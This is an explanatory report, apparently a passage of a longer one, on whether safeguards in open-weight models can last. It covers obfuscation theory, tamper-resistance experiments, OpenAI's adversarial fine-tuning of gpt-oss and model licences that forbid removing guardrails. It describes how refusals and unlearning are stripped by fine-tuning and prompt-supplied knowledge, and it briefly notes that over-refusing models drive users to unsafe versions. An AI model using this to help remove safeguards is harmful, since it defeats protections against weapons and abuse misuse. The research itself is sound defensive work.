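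In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that someone with a copy learns no more than someone who can only send it inputs. They constructed programs that no obfuscator can protect in this way. In simplified form, such a program contains two long random passwords. If a user enters the first password, it returns the second. If a user enters another program, it tests whether that program turns the first password into the second, and if so it reveals its secrets. Someone who can only send inputs would have to guess a password, but someone who has a copy, however scrambled, can enter the copy into itself. The copy passes the test because it still behaves like the original.

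The paper calls this a "somewhat contrived counterexample", which leaves open whether an obfuscator could hide many useful programs. Under widely believed assumptions, the paper extends the result to circuits with only a few layers of threshold gates, which add up their inputs and switch on if the total is high enough. Such circuits look rather like simple neural networks, but the proof shows only that some of them can't be hidden, and gives no reason to think that a trained language model is one of those. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) shows that storing the hidden program as a quantum state doesn't avoid the general impossibility either.

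In an essay for non-specialists, Barak was also sceptical of the obfuscation that companies use, which nobody has defined precisely enough to prove secure. Someone builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, someone breaks it, and the cycle starts again. He pointed out that surviving a test period means little, because attackers will try things the testers never thought of. A developer that tests a safeguard in its weights only against known attacks has the same problem.

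Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to achieve this for programs in general, if four long-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they appear.

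This weaker kind is still useful. In *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, Barak (2016) imagines someone going on holiday who gives a colleague a program containing the key to all their email. The program decrypts only messages about one project, and the colleague cannot extract the key. Researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to build encryption that works this way. A developer might hope to obfuscate a model together with a filter, so that users receive only the answers the filter allows and can't remove the filter. But users also couldn't study or fine-tune the model in the usual way, and allowing them to do so is much of the reason for publishing weights.

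This takes too much computation and storage to be practical for now. Barak describes an early implementation that turned a circuit of 16 OR gates, a trivial calculation, into 31 gigabytes. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, estimates that the better-proved methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer method, which he covers in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), relies on less tested assumptions to reduce the time from "galactic" to "planetary", which is still infeasible.

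Even perfect obfuscation could not enforce every restriction. Buterin notes that an obfuscated program can't prevent anyone from copying it. A model meant to stop after a hundred uses could not enforce that limit alone, because the user could save a fresh copy and go back to it whenever the limit was reached.

### Making a program impossible to copy

Ordinary bits are easy to copy because a machine can read them without disturbing them. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, first presented in 2009, Aaronson (2011) says this is why makers of software and music CDs have had trouble with copy protection. Measuring an unknown quantum state generally disturbs it, so nobody can simply read it and write out a second one. Aaronson asks whether a company could therefore sell a program as a quantum state that the buyer could run but not duplicate.

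Aaronson proved that such copy protection is possible for any program that nobody can efficiently learn from its inputs and outputs, provided that everyone has access to a certain "quantum oracle". The oracle is an imaginary device that performs particular operations on request, so the theorem is evidence that copy protection might be possible, not a way to build it. The program must be hard to learn because a buyer who could reconstruct it from its outputs would not need to copy the quantum state. Aaronson excluded methods that rely on repeated contact with a server because he wanted users to hold the complete program.

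Researchers have had mixed results without the oracle. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, some unlearnable programs cannot be copy-protected. According to *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026), researchers have since protected a broad class of functions, under a definition of security that tests each pirated copy on separately chosen inputs. For point functions, which only recognise one secret value, they still have no scheme that is provably secure without an oracle.

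It is also unclear whether neural networks would qualify. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) observes that designers build networks to be accurate, not to stop people from working out the weights by sending queries. Copy protection would limit only the number of copies, so someone with a single protected copy of an image model could still make any image the model can produce.

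### What remains unproved about neural networks

None of these results shows how hard it is to remove a safeguard from a real neural network. Barak and colleagues' proof concerns specially constructed programs, and Aaronson studied copying rather than alteration. The darknet argument is a forecast about how people share files, based on the assumption that some of them will break the lock.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) comes closer. It proves limits on safeguards meant to slow harmful fine-tuning, but not on other kinds, and suggests that researchers look instead at cryptography or changes to the network's design. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers mathematically verifiable security promising, but notes that nobody has yet demonstrated it in a model as large as the leading ones.

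Leaving an ability out of the file is not a certain safeguard either. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to do this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that a model that has never seen the material will not necessarily need a lot of further training to learn it. How fast a model learns depends on how its answers change when its weights are adjusted, and this can differ between two models that hold the same information about a subject. A model may also have picked up related knowledge that makes the missing part easy to learn.

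Users may not need to train the model to restore knowledge that was removed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that they can include it in a prompt instead. But they must first have the knowledge, so removing it from the model could still hinder someone who doesn't know where to find it.

### Delay, cost and inconvenience

Biddle and colleagues concluded that a lock's usefulness depends on how fast copies spread. A sophisticated lock would achieve nothing if a copy instantly reached everyone who wanted it. If people shared only within small, isolated groups, though, even a weak lock would be highly effective, because one expert's success would help only that expert's group. Real networks are somewhere in between, so the engineers called for measurements of the speed of spread, which they named the "diffusion constant".

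A safeguard can thus reduce misuse even if someone is almost certain to strip it out. As an invented example, suppose a model without safeguards would cause 1,000 harmful incidents, spread evenly over its first year. A safeguard prevents all misuse for three months, until a stripped copy appears. After that, half of the people who would have misused the model can't find the copy, can't run it or don't bother. The number of incidents falls to 375, although the safeguard has failed by the standard of the download calculation.

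The value of reducing or delaying misuse depends on the harm. Even a partial reduction in sexual images of real people is valuable because it means fewer victims. If the danger is that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, one determined user may be enough to cause the harm, and a delay is useful mainly if others use the time to prepare.

Biddle and colleagues also argued that stronger locks may drive customers to the darknet, because a locked song is less attractive than a free copy without restrictions. Similarly, a model that refuses too many harmless requests could send ordinary users to versions with the refusals removed, making those versions better known and easier to find.

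Experiments have measured how much work it takes to remove some safeguards, but not how much misuse those safeguards prevent. To estimate that, researchers would also need to know when a version without the safeguards first appeared, how soon ordinary users could find it, how many people used it and whether it worked as well as the original. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, because one person may download a model many times and one company may serve it to thousands.

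The hardest thing to measure would be what people did when the safeguard stopped them. In the invented example, if all 625 missing incidents happened with another model instead, the safeguard prevented no misuse. Researchers could learn more by comparing total misuse, across all models, after similar releases with and without a safeguard. They would need to account for which other models were available at the time.

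## Experiments on safeguards trained into the weights

Researchers can directly measure how much work it takes to remove a safeguard from a model's weights. They give a tester a fixed amount of computing, data and time to tamper with an open-weight model, then check whether the model now helps with harmful requests and whether it still does ordinary tasks well. The second check matters because tampering can damage a model, and a model that can no longer reason is of little use to a criminal even if it complies with every request.

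In these tests, safeguards that train a model not to use a dangerous ability have performed very differently from safeguards that prevent the model from learning it.

### How easily refusals come off

Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of such requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it when it refuses. This changes how the model answers but leaves most of its knowledge of the subject in place.

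*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such training survives tampering. The researchers subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) to nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings of each kind on each model. They measured the results with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how specifically and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. They counted an attempt only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

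All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Two of the nine kinds of tampering used only harmless data, to imitate a company adapting a model to its own work, and these also made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its medical notes could therefore accidentally weaken the model's refusals. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, lists this accidental loss as a separate risk.

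The 90% condition kept the experiment from exaggerating what an attacker gains. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, the top-scoring version of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. It agreed to harmful requests but had probably lost much of its ability to help with them.

Larger models resisted tampering no better in a smaller trial, where the same group raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model to 0.86 and that of a 70-billion-parameter model to 0.93. Both scores were slightly above those of the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. Size may still offer some protection, because fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill. In their framework, Z.AI and Concordia AI therefore expect well-resourced groups to do most of the tampering with leading models, though any of these groups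 can publish the altered model for everyone else.

### TAR and the attempt to make safeguards last

Unlearning goes further than refusal training. The developer trains a finished model until it does badly on a chosen subject, while trying to preserve its performance on everything else. By 2024 researchers knew that a little fine-tuning usually brought the knowledge back. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a remedy called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

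TAR rehearses the attack. The developer first applies ordinary unlearning, then makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy on the forbidden subject for a few dozen steps, a step being one round of adjustments to the weights. The developer measures how much the copy has recovered and adjusts the original so that the same tampering would recover less. This repeats hundreds of times, and each round tries to reduce a total of the form

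*a* × (what the tampered copy has recovered) + *b* × (damage to ordinary answers).

The numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between security and usefulness. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues made *a* four times as large as *b*.

The researchers also had to choose how to measure recovery. An earlier approach trained the model so that an attacker's error would rise sharply, but they found that this disrupted only the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker caught up. It worked better to train the model so that a tampered copy would spread its guesses evenly across the possible answers. Eventually, the guesses stayed evenly spread throughout the rehearsed attack.

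The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and up to 26 variations of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. Dangerous knowledge was measured with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert topics close to weapons and hacking. The questions leave out directly hazardous information. Guessing scores 25%. The table gives average scores in per cent and includes RMU, an earlier unlearning method, for comparison.

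| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before and after tampering | TAR, before and after tampering | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2, then 64.9 | 28.1, then 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5, then 46.0 | 28.4, then 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5, then 42.2 | 23.6, then 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

Tampering undid most of RMU's effect, while the TAR model's scores stayed much closer to those expected from guessing. But TAR lowered scores on the remaining subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points even before any tampering. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After tampering, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful test requests, against 72.5% for the ordinary model, and scored 6.3 on a conversation test, against 8.1. Tamirisa and colleagues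 acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the attacks simulated during its training.

### What happened when other people tested TAR

O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their 2025 comparison of safeguards with data filtering because it took a lot of computation and was hard to apply well. Two groups that had re-tested it had also reported that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

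Hossain and colleagues then tested a TAR model that its developers had published. Its worst score after tampering was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's 0.88, which is some improvement. But before any tampering, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The group also applied TAR itself to three models. TAR lowered the average score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two. These tests measured refusals, where TAR had been weaker from the start, so they don't directly contradict the knowledge scores in the table.

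Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, re-tested TAR and a newer safeguard, SEAM, which is meant to make a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. They got harmful answers from models protected by each, without any fine-tuning, because the models still had the knowledge. They also found that such safeguards generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

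Defences other than TAR have failed too. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt six, and four of them left the average score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of an unprotected model's. The other two didn't prevent the tampering either, and they reduced the Llama models' scores on MMLU-Pro from 38–46% to 7–9%.

One problem is that designers tend to test their defences against attacks the defences can survive. Hossain and colleagues showed how much this matters with a defence called Booster. They tuned its settings against a deliberately weak attack, and it cut that attack's score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack still scored at least 0.82 against every version of Booster they tried. According to Hossain and colleagues, a survey by Casper and colleagues found that designers often report defences withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the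 best have lasted several hundred in outside tests.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, summarises research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. A likely reason is that training a finished model leaves its underlying knowledge largely intact. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who compared the effect of such training to a "wrapper" around the model's abilities, which a little more training can remove.

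### Removing the material before training

*Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, avoided this problem by training models from the start without the material, in this case biology related to weapons. It again measured the models' knowledge with WMDP questions.

Their filter works in two stages. First, a simple program searches every training document for technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look and go straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small model reads the rest and estimates whether each contains dangerous material or only ordinary biology. Because the search clears most of the text, the second stage used only 0.83% as much computing as training the main model. The whole filtering run took about a day and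 a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For their strictest models, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had caught, which was 8.42% of the main training documents and 9.36% of those in a final phase that used more specialised text. In a milder version, they used the sorting model in the final phase and removed about 5% of that phase's documents.

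The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. Since the models had the same design and differed in their training data, the filter's effect was unusually easy to isolate.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology questions, so a model could gain marks without knowing the biology. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and created a second test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, but showed no loss on tests of other knowledge, common sense and reading.

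The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout. The researchers estimate that they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training. One kind of attack on the models' internal workings raised their scores on the multiple-choice test but failed on the stricter test, so the models may only have become better at guessing.

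The same study also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the forbidden subject. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own work is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

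Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well, which means they could use facts they lacked once the prompt supplied them. Circuit breaking helped because it interfered with the model's use of the summary. Combining the two safeguards gave better protection overall than either alone, but none of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt.

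O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find such a paper could read it without the model, though the model's explanation might still help a beginner.

The researchers also tried replacing the removed documents with false ones, hoping this would make the correct information harder to train into the model later than filtering alone did. The false documents offered no clear advantage over filtering, and training on them often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

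### Why filtering seemed to do nothing in gpt-oss

In the same month, August 2025, OpenAI published evidence that looked much less encouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI had screened the model's training text with filters first made for GPT-4o and had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared it with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved in this way. After they trained the refusals out of o4-mini with the same data they had used on gpt-oss, the two models did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had made no substantial difference.

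This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance* because the two teams removed very different amounts of data. O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document with enough suspicious terms, including a lot of harmless biology. OpenAI kept about half of the data in the datasets it reduced. Suppose a fact appears in 200 documents. Discarding half of them at random leaves about 100, while discarding 99% leaves two. A model could easily learn the fact from 100 documents but miss it with only two.

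The OpenAI comparison also reveals little about the filters from GPT-4o, because the only difference that Wallace and colleagues describe between the training data of gpt-oss and o4-mini is the halving. The two models also differed in other ways, which could have hidden a small effect. OpenAI's biology tests also included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where a model that reasons well may make up for missing facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues mostly measured whether a model knew a particular fact.

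Model size could also matter, because a larger model may need fewer examples to learn the same thing, and gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering. They conclude from the two studies that the details of a filter probably matter a good deal, but note that developers often don't disclose how much they removed. Neither team tested a thorough filter on a model as large as gpt-oss, though a leading developer would find that experiment the most useful.

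### Which abilities a filter can remove

Filtering has worked much less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to tamper with than models trained on unfiltered text. That group and one other had found that models trained on such filtered text were sometimes more vulnerable to manipulative prompts. Both suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

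O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would explain why the same technique succeeds with virology and fails with rudeness. Specialised scientific knowledge is precise, and a model gets it from a small share of its training documents. If those documents are missing, little in the rest of the text can replace them. Being insulting or going along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn either from ordinary language.

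The breadth of the filtered subject also seems to matter. Casper and colleagues report better results from filtering whole fields of science or engineering than from filtering narrow topics within them. When only a narrow topic is filtered, the rest of the field stays in the training data, and perhaps the model learns from it most of what it needs to work out the topic.

Skills with both good and bad uses are even harder to remove. A programmer needs much the same knowledge to find and repair a security flaw as to exploit one. If a developer removed enough training text to prevent exploitation, the model would probably become worse at repair. Bengio and colleagues add that developers are reluctant to give up strong coding ability because customers value it. Casper and colleagues consider the overall problem an open question.

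Filtering training data looks like a poor way to enforce a ban on sexual images of real people. A developer could leave sexual images out of the data, but the pictures a user would need to restore that ability are easy to find. Good data on dangerous biology, by contrast, is scarce and takes expertise to assemble. The experiments here all used text models, so they don't establish how long such a filter would last in an image model.

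### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before gpt-oss was released, Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker and trained the model to see how dangerous it could become. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best internal training methods and did not release the resulting models.

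The researchers began by training the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with mild adjustments the model kept its performance on general tests. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it specialist data and a web browser. They trained another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles.

The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the biology version beat the expert score of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a leading hosted OpenAI model of the time, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit,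 it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The cybersecurity version hardly improved. The original had no refusals to remove on these tasks, and most of its failures came from general problems such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Neither o3 nor any version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Repeated attempts helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them.

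OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results. The company asked whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached that level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, even after this training. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

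OpenAI tested what the model could do without its refusals and judged the release on that basis, so it did not need to assume the refusals would last. Such testing seems to have been unusual. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which appeared a month earlier, found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers were comprehensively testing their models with the safeguards removed.

When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, it did not fine-tune the rival models for harm, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This probably made gpt-oss look relatively worse. There is a more serious problem with judging each release by how much it adds to what is already available. Ten releases in a row could each add a little and together take open models past a level of capability that nobody would have accepted in one step. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem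 themselves and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute capability.

### What small models and fixed budgets cannot show

One successful attack proves that people can remove a safeguard, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that they can't, as Barak observed of obfuscators. Many testers have removed refusals from many models, so there is strong evidence against relying on training a model to refuse to use an ability it has. The evidence that a model without an ability will stay without it is promising, but it comes mostly from failed attacks on a few small models. O'Brien and colleagues accept that different tampering might extract more from their models than they managed to.

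Their budget of seventeen hours on two chips was also modest, far below the million dollars or more that Wallace and colleagues allowed their hypothetical attacker. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle may be getting good data. The WMDP questions and documents cost over 200,000 dollars to create, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous data, which could be much harder to assemble. But nobody knows how much dangerous data an attacker would need.

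OpenAI's experiments had a larger budget but were not exhaustive either. Wallace and colleagues did not put gpt-oss through a further round of basic training on the documents that had been filtered out, which they say might have made it more capable. They also used simple tools and relatively small sets of specialist data.

How to interpret a test result depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this unstated, and proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. A safeguard that resists 10,000 steps might defeat a lone amateur with a rented computer and no suitable data. It might only delay a state laboratory that already employs biologists, though such a laboratory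 would also need the model less.

The results for small models also may not hold for large ones. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their models passed 50% on the standard biology test. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and never learned to hold a conversation or carry out long tasks. A more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from related science, or make better use of a paper in its prompt.

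Developers of hosted models now face the same problem of proving that a danger is absent. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can still correct a hosted model after release. OpenAI got its favourable result for gpt-oss using the training methods and tools it had in August 2025, but people can apply later methods and tools to the same released weights.

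## What model licences say and whether they can be enforced

A developer can use a licence to forbid people from removing a safeguard, even if it cannot stop them from doing so. Most open weights come with a licence that permits use of the model under certain conditions. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use as long as people keep the notices that came with the files. Some developers add use restrictions, which forbid particular uses. Google and NVIDIA both did this but have since moved their newest models to permissive terms.

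### What Google can do about a downloaded Gemma

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. The *Gemma Terms of Use* cover the versions before Gemma 4, which came out in April 2026. People accept the terms by using a model, wherever they got it. They must not use it for anything illegal or anything on Google's list of prohibited uses, and if they pass on the model or a derivative, they must bind the next user to the same restrictions. A different model trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma also counts as a derivative, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights.

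Two clauses in Google's Gemma terms apply to copies people already have. Google "reserves the right to restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use it reasonably believes breaks the terms. If Google ends someone's licence for a breach, that person must delete every copy of Gemma and of any derivative models.

Google can remotely control some uses of Gemma, because the terms also cover hosted services. But it has no connection to weights stored on someone's own computer. Google could have created one by supplying Gemma only inside a program that must get approval from a server before it runs. Instead, it published ordinary weights that many other companies' programs can load. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, advertises that the smaller new models run "completely offline" on phones, where they could not receive a command to stop.

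Deletion depends on the user in the same way. To force it, Google would have to learn of the breach, identify who was responsible and probably get a court order. A company would take the order seriously because its managers could be punished for keeping a copy, but someone who downloaded the model under a false name could ignore it.

### How NVIDIA added a guardrail clause and dropped it

The chip maker NVIDIA also publishes open weights. The conditions for use in its June 2024 Open Model License did not mention safeguards (NVIDIA, 2024). By April 2025 NVIDIA had added a clause that automatically ended users' rights if they bypassed, disabled or weakened a "safety guardrail" in the model, with no exceptions. Read literally, the clause would have applied to a company whose harmless fine-tuning accidentally weakened the model's refusals, as happened in the tests by Hossain and colleagues.

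In October 2025 NVIDIA softened the clause so that users lost their rights only if they removed a "Guardrail" without having a "substantially similar" one that suited their use. The licence did not define how similar the replacement had to be, so a company that removed trained refusals and added an external filter could not be sure it had kept its rights. The definition of "Guardrail" also included encryption, authentication and digital rights management, which makes the clause look like a private version of section 1201, the American ban on breaking digital locks. But NVIDIA's clause could only withdraw a permission that NVIDIA had given, while section 1201 applies even to people who have not agreed to a licence.

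On 2 April 2026 NVIDIA (2026) released a new agreement without the clause. In May the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced that NVIDIA would publish future versions of four model families under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models. By August NVIDIA was using it for 19 models, according to *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the Foundation's application to have the licence recognised as open source.

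| | Earlier Gemma models | NVIDIA, October 2025 | NVIDIA, April 2026 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses forbidden | Google's list of prohibited uses, and anything illegal | Uses that conflict with NVIDIA's "Trustworthy AI" terms | None listed, but users must obey export and sanctions law | None |
| Events that end the licence | Google may end it for any breach | Disabling a guardrail without a similar one, or suing over copyright or patents in the model | Suing over copyright or patents in the model or its output | Suing over copyright or patents in the model, except in reply to a lawsuit |
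| What people must pass on with a copy | The terms, a notice and binding use restrictions | The licence and a notice | The licence and existing notices | The licence and existing notices |

The litigation clause is the only real threat left in NVIDIA's newer licences. It protects NVIDIA and other users of the model from lawsuits, but it does not protect people whom a user might harm.

NVIDIA still applies guardrail clauses to some models. Its Community Model License, which covers some of them, forbids users from bypassing a guardrail. NVIDIA also still lists its robotics family, Isaac GR00T, under the Open Model License and Apache 2.0, although the May announcement included it in the change.

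### The reasons the companies gave

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on the same day as NVIDIA's new agreement. On its open-source blog, Google said that developers needed "autonomy, control, and clarity in licensing" and could now build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service" (*Gemma 4*, 2026). In the launch announcement, it said it had listened to feedback. By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, too many for Google to have checked for forbidden uses.

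In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Kari Briski, NVIDIA's vice president for generative AI, spoke of "a simpler, more consistent standard". The Foundation said organisations were looking for alternatives to restrictive and fragmented terms. Dolan mentions academic researchers who struggled to work out which licence belonged on which part of a release, and corporate legal teams whose comments led to version 1.1.

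These reasons all concern making models easier to adopt. Neither company announced that its restrictions had failed or that it had stopped worrying about misuse. Competition probably played a part, since a business choosing between two similar open models has a reason to take the one its lawyers can approve faster. If so, a developer that keeps its use restrictions may lose users to one that drops them, whether or not the restrictions work.

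### Limits that other developers kept

Meta has been slower to relax its terms. Its policy for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from 2024, prohibits users from intentionally removing safety measures or enabling functions that Meta has disabled. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also requires anyone who builds on that model to begin the new model's name with "Llama". The consultancy IntuitionLabs notes that the Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model's output to improve any other AI model, and that Meta narrowed this rule for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. Tencent, a Chinese company, keeps a similar rule for its Hunyuan models and does not license them for the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

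Other developers have kept mainly commercial conditions. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025 under the MIT licence with one added requirement, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue prominently display the model's name. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral published its trillion-parameter model that October under an adapted MIT licence, which lets people use the model freely unless they sell hosting of it. Without that condition, Mistral could have to compete with cloud companies that sell access to its own model.

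Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) said customers had told it that open weights put them in control of their AI, but it used its own licence rather than a standard permissive one. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) warned businesses to expect tradeoffs in the terms.

Moonshot and Mistral aimed their conditions at large companies that are easy to find and worth suing. A ban on harassment is aimed at people who may be hard to find and not worth suing. Commercial conditions may therefore last longer than restrictions on harmful use, even if developers care equally about both.

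### Whether there is a copyright to license

The most thorough criticism of these licences is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. They argue that American law probably gives developers no copyright in their weights.

A software licence usually gets its force from copyright. Copying someone's program without permission is infringement, so the owner can give permission on conditions. Anyone who breaks the conditions loses the permission, and even a stranger who has never seen the licence can infringe. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people don't need permission under copyright law to copy them, so losing it has little effect on them. This made NVIDIA's guardrail clause weak, because its only stated penalty was the loss of the licence. Google's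 deletion clause is a promise by the user, so Google might be able to enforce it as a contract even without a copyright, but only against people who had made the promise.

Henderson and Lemley give two main grounds for doubting that copyright covers model weights. The first is that American copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produces without a person's creative input, and compares a prompt to the instructions that a client gives a commissioned artist. Training seems similar to them, because the developer chooses the data and the method but the training process works out the billions of numbers in the weights. The second ground is that American copyright excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation. A computer uses weights to turn an input into an output, which makes them look like part of a process.

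A developer could reply that courts have protected object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, since the 1980s. Like weights, object code is unreadable to people and makes a machine do something. Most defendants who won software cases by arguing that what they copied was functional had copied only part of a program, such as its interface, whereas people who download weights copy the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from instructions that a programmer wrote by hand, while nobody writes weights.

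A developer is unlikely to hold copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. Most developers do not own that data, and collecting everything available on the internet involves too little creative choice to qualify for protection. Copyright is more likely to cover the programs supplied with a model, because people wrote them. But others can usually write a replacement that runs the same weights without much difficulty, so copyright in the programs gives a developer little control over the model.

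No court had settled the question when Henderson and Lemley wrote, and they call their conclusion only likely. They cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canadian and European law. The European Union also has a separate database right, which the United States lacks. OpenMDW-1.1 seems written to allow for this uncertainty, because it grants every copyright, patent, database and trade secret right in the materials without specifying which exist.

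### People who never agreed

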